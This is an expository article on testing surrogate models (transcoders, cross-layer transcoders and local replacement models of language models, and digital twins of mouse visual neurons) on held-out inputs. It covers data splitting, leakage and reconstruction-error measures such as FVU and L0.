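# Testing surrogate models of neural networks and of neurons on held-out inputs

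## What replacement models and digital twins are

When researchers in machine learning and neuroscience cannot interpret a neural network directly, they often train a second model, the surrogate, to imitate the original network, then experiment on the surrogate. A result found on the surrogate matters only if it also holds for the original, so its value depends on how closely the two match and how researchers checked the match.

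In work on language models, the usual surrogate is a replacement model, which is the original network with some of its parts swapped for parts that people find easier to interpret. Anyone who has a language model's weights can already run it as often as they like, so researchers build replacement models to get components whose roles they can understand. In neuroscience, the usual surrogate is a digital twin, a network that predicts how particular recorded neurons respond to any image or video. Digital twins are ordinary deep networks and no easier to interpret than others. Neuroscientists build them because they can show a program a million stimuli but can show a mouse only about an hour's worth.

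### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over the earlier positions, called the attention pattern, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

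Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and token $t$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Each part adds its output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and say that components read from it and write to it. Because the vector at any layer is a sum of contributions, one can ask how much of it came from each earlier component. Transformers also normalise the vector before each part reads it, dividing it by a measure of its size. Normalisation matters below because this division is not a linear operation.

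Neurons in such a network are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Trying to understand the network by looking at the texts that activate each neuron therefore mostly fails. Polysemanticity seems to be partly due to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

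### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a second MLP that takes the same input as the original MLP and approximates the same output, with many more units, of which only a few are active at once. The units are its features. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained, the encoder turns the MLP's input $x$ into a list of feature activations,

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

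where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder turns the activations back into an output,

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Every feature thus owns two vectors. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what the feature then adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activation. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

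$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate, and nobody can derive the right value from theory.

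Sparsity often makes the features readable. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features from a transcoder on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, with 50 from a competing method. They judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, without knowing which method it came from. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the 50 transcoder features, a possible pattern in eight, and none in one.

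The rival was the sparse autoencoder, an older tool with the same architecture and a different target. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so its features describe what the network represents at one point. A transcoder's features take over a step of the computation, and this has a practical benefit. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $i'$ at the same token is

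$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big),$$

the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product does not depend on the input. Researchers can compute it from the weights alone, whereas with sparse autoencoders the path runs through the original MLP and changes with every prompt. The same trick works on the vocabulary: for one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found from the weights that the tokens with the largest direct effect were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames.

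A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature write to several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built theirs at the AI company Anthropic. The features of layer $\ell$ still read from the residual stream at that layer alone,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

where JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. But each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every layer above it, and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all the features at or below that layer send there:

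$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

If one allows only the term $\ell' = \ell$, an ordinary per-layer transcoder is left, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an application to image models, calls it a degenerate case of the CLT. (*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training both kinds, adds a constant bias to the decoders.)

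The loss again has two parts, now summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. Multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors prevents a feature from reducing its penalty by shrinking its activation and lengthening its decoder vectors, which would leave its output unchanged. The reconstruction term compares the copy with the original at every layer, not only at the final output. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes it harder for the copy to reach the right answer through a different computation from the original's,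 but they say it does not guarantee this.

The CLT has extra decoders because neighbouring layers often repeat one another. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to follow, but if the original model amplifies the signal layer by layer, the CLT hides that.

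Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, using about 3 billion tokens of text for the largest. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, they trained CLTs of up to 30 million features, using about 16 billion tokens. They estimate that outsiders would need about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor to train a CLT of 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model, and about 3,800 hours to train one of 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

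### The full and the local replacement model

The full replacement model is the original network with each layer's MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Attention patterns are recomputed from the modified residual stream. From the second replaced layer on, the CLT's inputs are therefore shifted by its own earlier errors, unlike the inputs it was trained on. These errors can compound with depth. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

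Because of that gap, researchers who want to explain one particular output build a local replacement model, which belongs to a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study that uses per-layer transcoders, sets out the same construction that Ameisen and colleagues use with CLTs:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators.
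2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders, and hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, add the error term $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed, as a constant.

The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. The input to the first MLP is the same in both models because nothing before it has changed. The transcoder produces $\hat{y}^{1}$, and adding the constant $y^{1} - \hat{y}^{1}$ gives $y^{1}$, the original MLP's output. The residual stream after the first layer is therefore the same too. The next attention layer applies the recorded pattern to an identical input and gives an identical output, so the second MLP's replacement receives the same input as the original MLP. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the final probabilities.

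The argument does not require $\varepsilon$ to be small. If a transcoder's features are never active and its output is always zero, its error terms equal the MLP outputs, and the local replacement model still reproduces every activation while explaining nothing. Exact agreement on the home prompt follows from adding the error terms, so it is not evidence of the transcoder's quality. For the same reason, the construction also works on quite different networks. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images in successive denoising steps, and reproduces the original's outputs up to floating-point error for one prompt at one step. If the prompt changes, the stored constants still come from the old prompt's computation, so agreement is no longer guaranteed.

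What the freezing buys is linearity. With attention patterns and denominators held constant, the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's own threshold, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. An attribution graph draws these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms (as "error nodes") and the candidate outputs, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

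$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so any explanation that one traces back to an error node stops there. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues obtained a graph in which features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promote the answer Austin. They treat such a graph as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because what it depicts is the local replacement model.

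The surrogate also leaves attention, one half of the transformer, unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". But because the surrogate takes the attention pattern as given, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

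### A digital twin of recorded neurons

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex with components typical of such models. They showed natural videos to awake mice on a treadmill and recorded thousands of neurons at a time with two-photon imaging, which detects light from a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium inside the cell. Software then estimated each neuron's activity from this light. They trained a network with four modules on these recordings.

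The core, which all neurons share, holds most of the network's capacity. It processes video with convolutional layers over space and time, then with a recurrent part that carries information from one moment to the next, and outputs 512 maps of visual features.

The readout is separate for each neuron and very small. It consists of a position $p^n$ in the maps, which corresponds to the spot in the visual field where the neuron is sensitive, a vector $w^n$ of 512 weights, and a bias $b^n$. If $h_t^n$ is the core's output at that position at time $t$, the predicted response is

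$$r_t^n = \exp\big(h_t^n \cdot w^n + b^n\big).$$

Two more modules account for the mouse's eye movements and behavioral state, which the experimenter does not control. Because the mouse moves its eyes, the same frame on the monitor falls differently on the retina from moment to moment. The perspective module uses the tracked position of the pupil to estimate how the eye has rotated, then traces rays from a model retina to the monitor to work out what the mouse was seeing. The modulation module receives running speed, pupil size and the rate of change of pupil size, which all correlate with changes in cortical activity, and passes a summary of the animal's state to the core. Leaving out either module reduced predictive accuracy by less than 3%. In experiments run on the twin, called in-silico experiments, the experimenter must therefore specify where the eye points and whether the mouse is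 running, as well as the stimulus.

All four modules train together, on the Poisson loss

$$\sum_{i,t} \big(r_t^i - y_t^i \log r_t^i\big),$$

with $y$ for the recorded and $r$ for the predicted response. For a repeated input this sum is smallest when $r$ equals the average of the recorded responses. The twin therefore aims at the mean response and makes no attempt to reproduce the scatter around it.

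One animal yields little data, so Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings pooled from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other modules for each new mouse, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video. The approach assumes that visual neurons in different mice use largely the same features, and the shared core predicted responses in new mice better than cores trained on one mouse.

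The loss for a neuron twin measures only how well the twin predicts the responses of the recorded neurons. The loss does not compare any layer of the core with the retina, the thalamus or any other stage on the way to the cortex, whereas a CLT's loss compares the CLT with the original network at every layer. So before any testing, there is less reason to expect a neuron twin to resemble its original internally than there is for a replacement model.

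### The engineering meaning of "digital twin"

The term "digital twin" is older than its use for neurons and has a stricter meaning outside neuroscience. It emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where it meant a simulation of one particular vehicle that uses sensor updates to mirror the life of its "flying twin". Willcox, Chung and colleagues (2023) presented the findings of a US National Academies committee on digital twins. The committee's report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), defines a digital twin as a virtual construct that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and informs decisions. The definition centres on a two-way link in which data from the physical system keep correcting the model, and the model drives changes in the physical system or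 in how people observe it. Validation must also be continual, because the physical system ages, the sensors change, and people use the model to answer new questions.

By this standard the mouse twin is only a predictive model. *Neural Digital Twins* (Habibi Bina, Baghernezhad and colleagues, 2026), a review aimed at brain-computer interfaces, distinguishes four levels by how data flow. A digital representation and a digital model have no live connection to the system and differ in how detailed they are. A digital shadow receives live data from the system, and a digital twin also acts back on it. A network fitted once to an hour of recordings and not updated afterwards is a digital model on this scale. Some neuroscientists close the loop by using the twin to design stimuli and then showing them to the same animal, but they do this as a one-off test and do not keep updating the twin afterwards.

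The committee accepts that other fields will define the term in their own way, and Wang and colleagues write of progress "towards" a functional digital twin of the mouse visual system. The usage is a problem only because the name suggests a standard of upkeep that neuron twins do not meet. An aircraft's regular sensor readings show when its twin has drifted from it, but detecting drift in a neuron twin requires another recording session with the mouse.

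### What one can ask of each original

Sometimes researchers cannot record the same neurons again. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then sliced the tissue for electron microscopy to map its wiring. The 14 scans yielded an average of 42 minutes of training data each. Wang and colleagues fitted a digital twin to those recordings. Researchers can keep running experiments on the twin after the tissue is gone, which Wang and colleagues rightly count as an advantage, but they cannot check its new predictions against the neurons it describes.

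None of these obstacles arise when the original is an artificial network. A language model's text may vary from run to run because software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but for a given input, the probabilities and the activations behind them are the same each time, up to rounding. Researchers can feed the model any input, record every internal value, alter one of them and run it again. If they doubt a surrogate's output on some prompt, they can run the original on that prompt.

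A brain responds differently to two showings of the same video. Recordings cover a fraction of the cells and end when the animal loses attention or the apparatus drifts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, they captured six or seven images a second. A local replacement model of a mouse is also impossible, because correcting the twin's error on a new video would require the neurons' true response to that video, which is what the twin is meant to predict.

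The available scores depend on whether the original is a trained network or a set of recorded neurons. For a trained network, a tester can compare the surrogate's numbers directly with the original's, and three measures are standard. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the quantity being reconstructed, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far the surrogate's output probabilities $q$ are from the original's $p$ and is zero when they are identical. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original rank the same output first. For recorded neurons, a tester must first estimate how much of the mismatch is recording noise, which even a perfect twin could not predict.

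## Stating the claim and choosing held-out inputs that can test it

A surrogate can be accurate enough for one conclusion and too inaccurate for another. Engineers therefore validate a model for a stated purpose, called its context of use, rather than in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends such a framework to makers of medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers only simulations built on physics or other first principles. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the main ideas to models that learn from data. A developer first writes down the question, then the model's role in answering it, then what would happen if the answer were wrong.

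Riskier uses of a model call for stricter tests. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants a model to pick out the trial participants who can safely go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a camera system checks how full each vial of a drug is. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

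Research surrogates differ in the same way. If a digital twin proposes images and the experimenter then shows them to the mouse, the recording tests the twin's predictions, so a mediocre twin only wastes time. But the MICrONS mouse's brain tissue no longer exists, so a new conclusion about that mouse depends on the twin alone.

### Five kinds of claim

Most conclusions that people draw from surrogates fall into five kinds. Each requires a quantity to measure and a population, the set of inputs over which the conclusion is supposed to hold.

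| Claim about the original | Quantity to measure | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Its output on a given input | The error on each input | All inputs of a stated kind |
| An average difference between two conditions | The error in the difference between the two averages | The inputs that make up each condition |
| A ranking or a maximum | Agreement on the order, or the original's shortfall on the surrogate's top choice | Every candidate in the comparison |
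| The effect of an internal change | The predicted effect against the effect of the same change in the original | Inputs, together with the places and sizes of the changes |
| The mechanism | Agreement at intermediate steps and under many internal changes | Inputs on which the mechanism is supposed to operate |

A surrogate can pass for one of these and fail for its neighbour. Write $e(x)$ for the surrogate's output minus the original's on input $x$. When someone uses the surrogate to estimate the difference between conditions $A$ and $B$, the estimate is off by

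$$\bar e_A - \bar e_B,$$

the average error in one condition minus the average error in the other. Suppose a twin overestimates a neuron's response by 2 spikes per second on every video. It fails as a predictor of outputs but gets every difference right. A second twin is never off by more than 0.2, but it errs upwards on moving images and downwards on still ones. It can show a preference for motion of up to 0.4 spikes per second in a neuron that has none.

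Whether a surrogate ranks candidates correctly depends on the size of its errors relative to the gaps between candidates. If three images drive a neuron to 10.0, 9.9 and 4.0 spikes per second, errors of 0.2 can swap the first two but can't bring the third to the top. After a swap, the claim that the top-ranked image drives the neuron most strongly would be false, but that image would still drive it strongly.

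Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a mouse's twin correctly predicted the orientation at which each neuron responds most. They showed mice and their twins the same moving noise patterns in 16 directions, fitted the same curve to both sets of responses, and compared the angles at the peaks. An orientation selectivity index measures how sharply a neuron's response depends on the angle. Among neurons whose index in the twin exceeded 0.5, 11% of the total, the median difference between twin and mouse was 4°. With the threshold at 0.3, which admitted 43% of neurons, it was 7°. The restriction is reasonable because a neuron that responds about equally to all angles has no clear preference to predict, but it means that even the 7° figure covers fewer than half the neurons. Because the threshold uses the twin's own index, a later user can apply it without recording from the mouse again.

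People who repeat an agreement figure can easily forget which population of inputs it describes. Ameisen and colleagues measured 50% agreement for their largest replacement model on prompts in the style of pretraining text. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text could be higher, since the filter removes easy tokens, or lower, since it also removes the original model's mistakes.

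Held-out inputs alone can't settle the last two kinds of claim. A local replacement model matches the original by construction on the prompt it was built for, so Ameisen and colleagues test its mechanism by comparing how the two models respond to perturbations. The tester has to hold out internal perturbations as well as inputs, because a perturbation used to choose the surrogate is no longer a valid test of it.

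### Splitting text

A transcoder's training examples are token positions, and a long document contains thousands of them. Neighbouring positions share a topic and an author, and attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. If positions are split at random, nearly every test position will have similar positions from the same document in the training set. The split should instead assign each document entirely to the training set or the test set.

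Splitting by document still fails when the same text occurs in two documents, as licences, news agency stories and website boilerplate often do. Near-duplicates can be found by comparing the short word sequences that documents share, and each group of them can then be assigned as a unit. A passage that is new to the transcoder may also have been in the language model's training data, and the model may process memorised text differently from new text. The description of the population should mention this, although it is not a leak.

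The dependence between positions also makes test sets look larger than they are. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent observations among $n$ positions, when each document supplies $m$ of them and errors within a document have correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a test set has 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and errors within a document have a correlation of only 0.05 (an invented figure), the 500,000 positions provide about as much information as 19,300 independent ones. The true margin of error is then about five times the one calculated by treating every position as independent. A simpler safeguard is to average the error within each document and treat the documents as the sample.

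The kind of text matters too. A base model is trained only to continue text, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer users, in a format where special markers separate the turns. If someone trains a transcoder on a base model's activations on web pages and applies it to the chat version in conversation, both the weights and the inputs have changed. Testing the transcoder on the base model with held-out web pages covers neither change, however carefully the pages were split. To support a claim about the chat model's conversations, the test has to run that model on conversations.

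For transcoders, a mismatched population is probably a greater danger than memorisation, because they train on billions of tokens and have little chance to memorise any one passage. Digital twins have far less data and go over it many times. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 512 steps, with five samples of 2.33 seconds at each step, or about 330 hours of video in total. A network trained on one hour of data from a single mouse would process each moment about 300 times.

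### Splitting recordings of neurons

For video, the worst mistake is to split by frame. Suppose a program sets aside a random 20% of the frames in a clip for testing. Both neighbours of a test frame will also be in the test set only 4% of the time, so the other 96% of test frames sit next to a nearly identical training frame. If a neuron's responses to consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, a model that copies the response to the neighbouring training frame scores 0.9 on those frames without modelling anything about vision. Holding out whole clips removes these neighbours from the training set, and the same model then scores about zero.

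Calcium imaging makes this worse because it is slower than video. Wang and colleagues scanned six or seven times a second and interpolated linearly between scans to match a video of about 30 frames a second, so the responses assigned to four or five consecutive frames come from the same pair of measurements. They avoided the problem by testing on videos that were not used in training.

Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect of such a split in a different task, in which a network separates the frames of an animated film into surface colour and lighting. Across three architectures, each trained three times, a random split by frame gave test scores 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher than a split by scene, which means the squared error was roughly 45 to 60% larger on new scenes than under the frame split. With longer training the gap exceeded 10 decibels, a tenfold difference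 in squared error. The paper is a single-author preprint and its data are not neural, but the gap arises because near-identical frames fall on both sides of the split, which would also happen in a neural recording.

Leakage can also reverse a ranking. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had predicted the scans from the internal activations of language models, and had shuffled sentences from the same passage between training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built a rival predictor with no linguistic content. It encoded only which sentences were close together in time within a passage. On the shuffled split, it beat GPT2-XL, the best-performing language model, and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL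 explained in two experiments. GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted best on the shuffled split, but its middle layers predicted best when each passage was kept whole. Across layers, the scores from the two splits had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76, so subtracting a fixed amount from the shuffled scores could not have corrected them.

A clip may be too small a unit for splitting data into training and test sets. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018), a study of how people judge personality from video, uses 15-second clips cut from about 3,000 YouTube videos, and 84% of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. It is safer to put all clips from one source video in the same set.

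Information can leak from training to test data through timing as well as content, because a brain's state and a recording's quality change slowly. In *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a benchmark for decoding what people see from electrodes on the scalp, accuracy was markedly higher on the first few images after the training block than on later ones. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared three ways of splitting brain scans of people listening to stories into training and test sets. Shuffled splits scored much higher than contiguous blocks, and trimming the edges of the blocks lowered scores further.

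Long blocks with wide gaps bring a different problem. Electrodes shift in the tissue and software starts to confuse one cell with another, so by the end of a session, activity attributed to one neuron may come from a different one. *BrainWideBench* (2026) therefore alternates five-minute blocks of training and test data through the session, with 20-second gaps between them. Longer blocks reduced leakage but made prediction harder. Blocks can also leave a test set unbalanced, as happened in several tasks of *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of recordings made with infrared light. No block length is right for every claim. Interleaved blocks are suitable if the twin will only describe one session, but if people will use it to predict next week's responses, the test data should come from next week.

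Test clips also need to be shown several times, because averaging over $n$ showings divides the variance of independent noise by $n$. Repeats also let the tester estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach on such noisy data. The usual estimates of this ceiling require repeats, as Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. All showings of a test clip must stay out of training. Each repeat takes recording time that could have gone to new training videos.

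Held-out clips from one mouse can support a claim about that mouse's recorded neurons, but a claim about mice in general needs held-out mice. Wang and colleagues tested their shared core on four mice not used to train it. The sample size for the general claim is four, even though those mice supplied more than 36,000 neurons. The researchers also counted by mouse in a separate comparison with an earlier model, where their statistical test treated each of three mice as one observation.

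### Keeping a third set untouched

Training sets a surrogate's weights, but people choose other settings, such as the sparsity penalty, the number of features and when to stop training. If they choose by the test score, they fit the surrogate to the test set. Suppose 20 configurations each have a true score of 0.60, and the limited size of the test set adds an independent error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.64 on average, but its expected score on fresh inputs is still 0.60. In practice, configurations are scored on the same test inputs and so share much of their error, which usually makes the inflation smaller than in this example, but it still grows with the number of configurations tried.

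Building and testing a surrogate requires three sets of inputs: one to train on, one to tune on, and one to open only when every choice is final. Machine learning researchers often call the tuning set the "validation set". The FDA avoids that word for tuning data, which is sensible because engineers use "validation" to mean the comparison with reality that comes after tuning.

The tuning set needs to be split as carefully as the test set. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) describes an error in earlier work, which drew training and validation frames from the same videos. As a result, the validation score did not show how well the network would do on new videos. With correct splits, the network's accuracy on new videos peaked at 46.5% on average, compared with 41.1% for always guessing the most common class.

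Wang and colleagues chose their settings on a preliminary group of mice, which they left out of the final results. Few laboratories have enough animals to do this. Feghhi and colleagues had only a few hundred sentences and used nested cross-validation. They set aside one part of the data for testing, chose the settings by splitting the rest again, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. Any rule for dropping neurons or prompts that the surrogate predicts poorly is also a setting, so researchers have to choose it before they look at the test set.

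## Measuring reconstruction error

The most direct check on a transcoder is to run the original model on the test inputs, record its MLP outputs, and measure how far the transcoder's outputs are from them. The raw squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which documents open transcoders and sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, notes that the lengths of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes this dependence on scale.

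### The definition and its variants

For one layer, let $y_t$ be the MLP's output vector at test token $t$, $\hat y_t$ the transcoder's reconstruction, and $\bar y$ the mean of $y_t$ over the test set. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat y_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar y \rVert^2}.$$

Many papers instead report the explained variance, $1 - \text{FVU}$. The FVU can exceed 1, which means that the transcoder does worse than always predicting the mean would.

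Suppose a layer's output has only two numbers and the test set has four tokens, with the mean output at (5, 2):

| Original $y_t$ | Reconstruction $\hat y_t$ | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 1) | (6, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (6, 3) | (6, 3) | 0 | 2 |

The errors add up to 2 and the distances to 8, so the FVU is 0.25.

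A "normalised error" may be uncentred, meaning that its denominator is $\sum_t \lVert y_t \rVert^2$, with no mean subtracted. In the example this sum is 124, and the score falls from 0.25 to 0.016. A transcoder that ignored its input and always returned (5, 2) would have an FVU of 1 but an uncentred error of only 0.065. The uncentred score is never higher than the FVU, and the gap grows with the length of the mean vector.

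A few very long vectors can largely determine the FVU. If we add a fifth token with output (105, 2), which the transcoder reconstructs as (104, 2), the mean moves to (25, 2), the denominator rises to 8,008, and the FVU drops to 0.0004, although the other four reconstructions are unchanged. If the transcoder instead returns (65, 2) for the fifth token, the FVU is 0.20, nearly all of it from that token.

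Real language models produce such vectors, often at the marker that opens a text. McDougall and colleagues therefore exclude the markers for padding and for the start and end of a sequence from their totals. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the first 200 positions of every text because sparse autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily, so including them would make the score look better.

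For a surrogate that covers $L$ layers, one can average the layers' scores or pool their errors before dividing:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell} \text{FVU}_\ell \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sum_\ell \sum_t \lVert y_t^\ell - \hat y_t^\ell \rVert^2}{\sum_\ell \sum_t \lVert y_t^\ell - \bar y^\ell \rVert^2}.$$

If one layer has a total variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.5, and another has a total variance of 99 and an FVU of 0.1, the average of their FVUs is 0.30, but the pooled FVU is 0.104. Pooling gives layers with large activations more influence on the score, and a training loss that adds up squared errors has the same bias. McDougall and colleagues counter this bias by rescaling each layer's activations separately before training.

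The same choice comes up within a layer. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, sums the errors over images, tokens and channels before dividing. Engels and colleagues, in the regressions described below, compute a score for each dimension and average the scores. Averaging per-token ratios is the riskiest option, since a token whose output lies near the mean has a denominator close to zero.

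Predicting the mean is also an easy baseline to beat. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, a fixed linear rule that carries activations forward from one denoising step to the next already explained 0.666 of the variance in the early steps. Adding the output of the sparse code raised this to 0.762. The sparse features therefore explained about 29% of the variance that the linear rule had left unexplained, but someone who saw only the final figure would credit them with three quarters of the total variance.

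### Why an error figure needs an L0

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Readers need it to judge an FVU, because a perfect FVU is trivial to get. An original MLP that uses ReLU already has the form of a transcoder, with its neurons as the features. Using it as its own transcoder gives an FVU of zero, but the many active neurons are as hard to interpret as before. A transcoder with no active features can only return a constant, so its FVU is 1 at best. Training with different sparsity penalties gives a curve of FVU against L0 between these two extremes, and researchers compare methods by their curves or at equal L0.

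*DifFRACT* compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the separate image and text streams of three layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. For each of these six cases, the researchers trained three models of each type with increasing penalties. Both types had to produce the MLP's output. Only the autoencoders also received that output as input, but the transcoders did as well as or slightly better than them at equal L0.

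Ameisen and colleagues reported the error of two CLTs when they published their method in March 2025. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, had a normalised error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. The Haiku CLT is worse on both measures despite having three times as many features. We can't tell why from these results, because the two underlying models differ in size and training.

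For both original models, the error fell as the CLT gained features. L0 stayed roughly the same for the 18-layer model. For Haiku, L0 would have risen with size, so Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty for larger CLTs, and L0 fell too. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because they found preliminary graphs interpretable at that level, so the L0 at which they report the error depends on their judgement of what people can read.

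Because these percentages measure squared error, they make the errors look smaller than they are. If the normalisation is the centred one defined above, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$ times as long as the typical deviation from the mean in the 18-layer model, and $\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$ times as long in Haiku. Both percentages are also averages over layers, and the error in a single layer could be much larger. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its average would be about 11.5% if one layer had an error of 100% and the other sixteen had errors of 6%.

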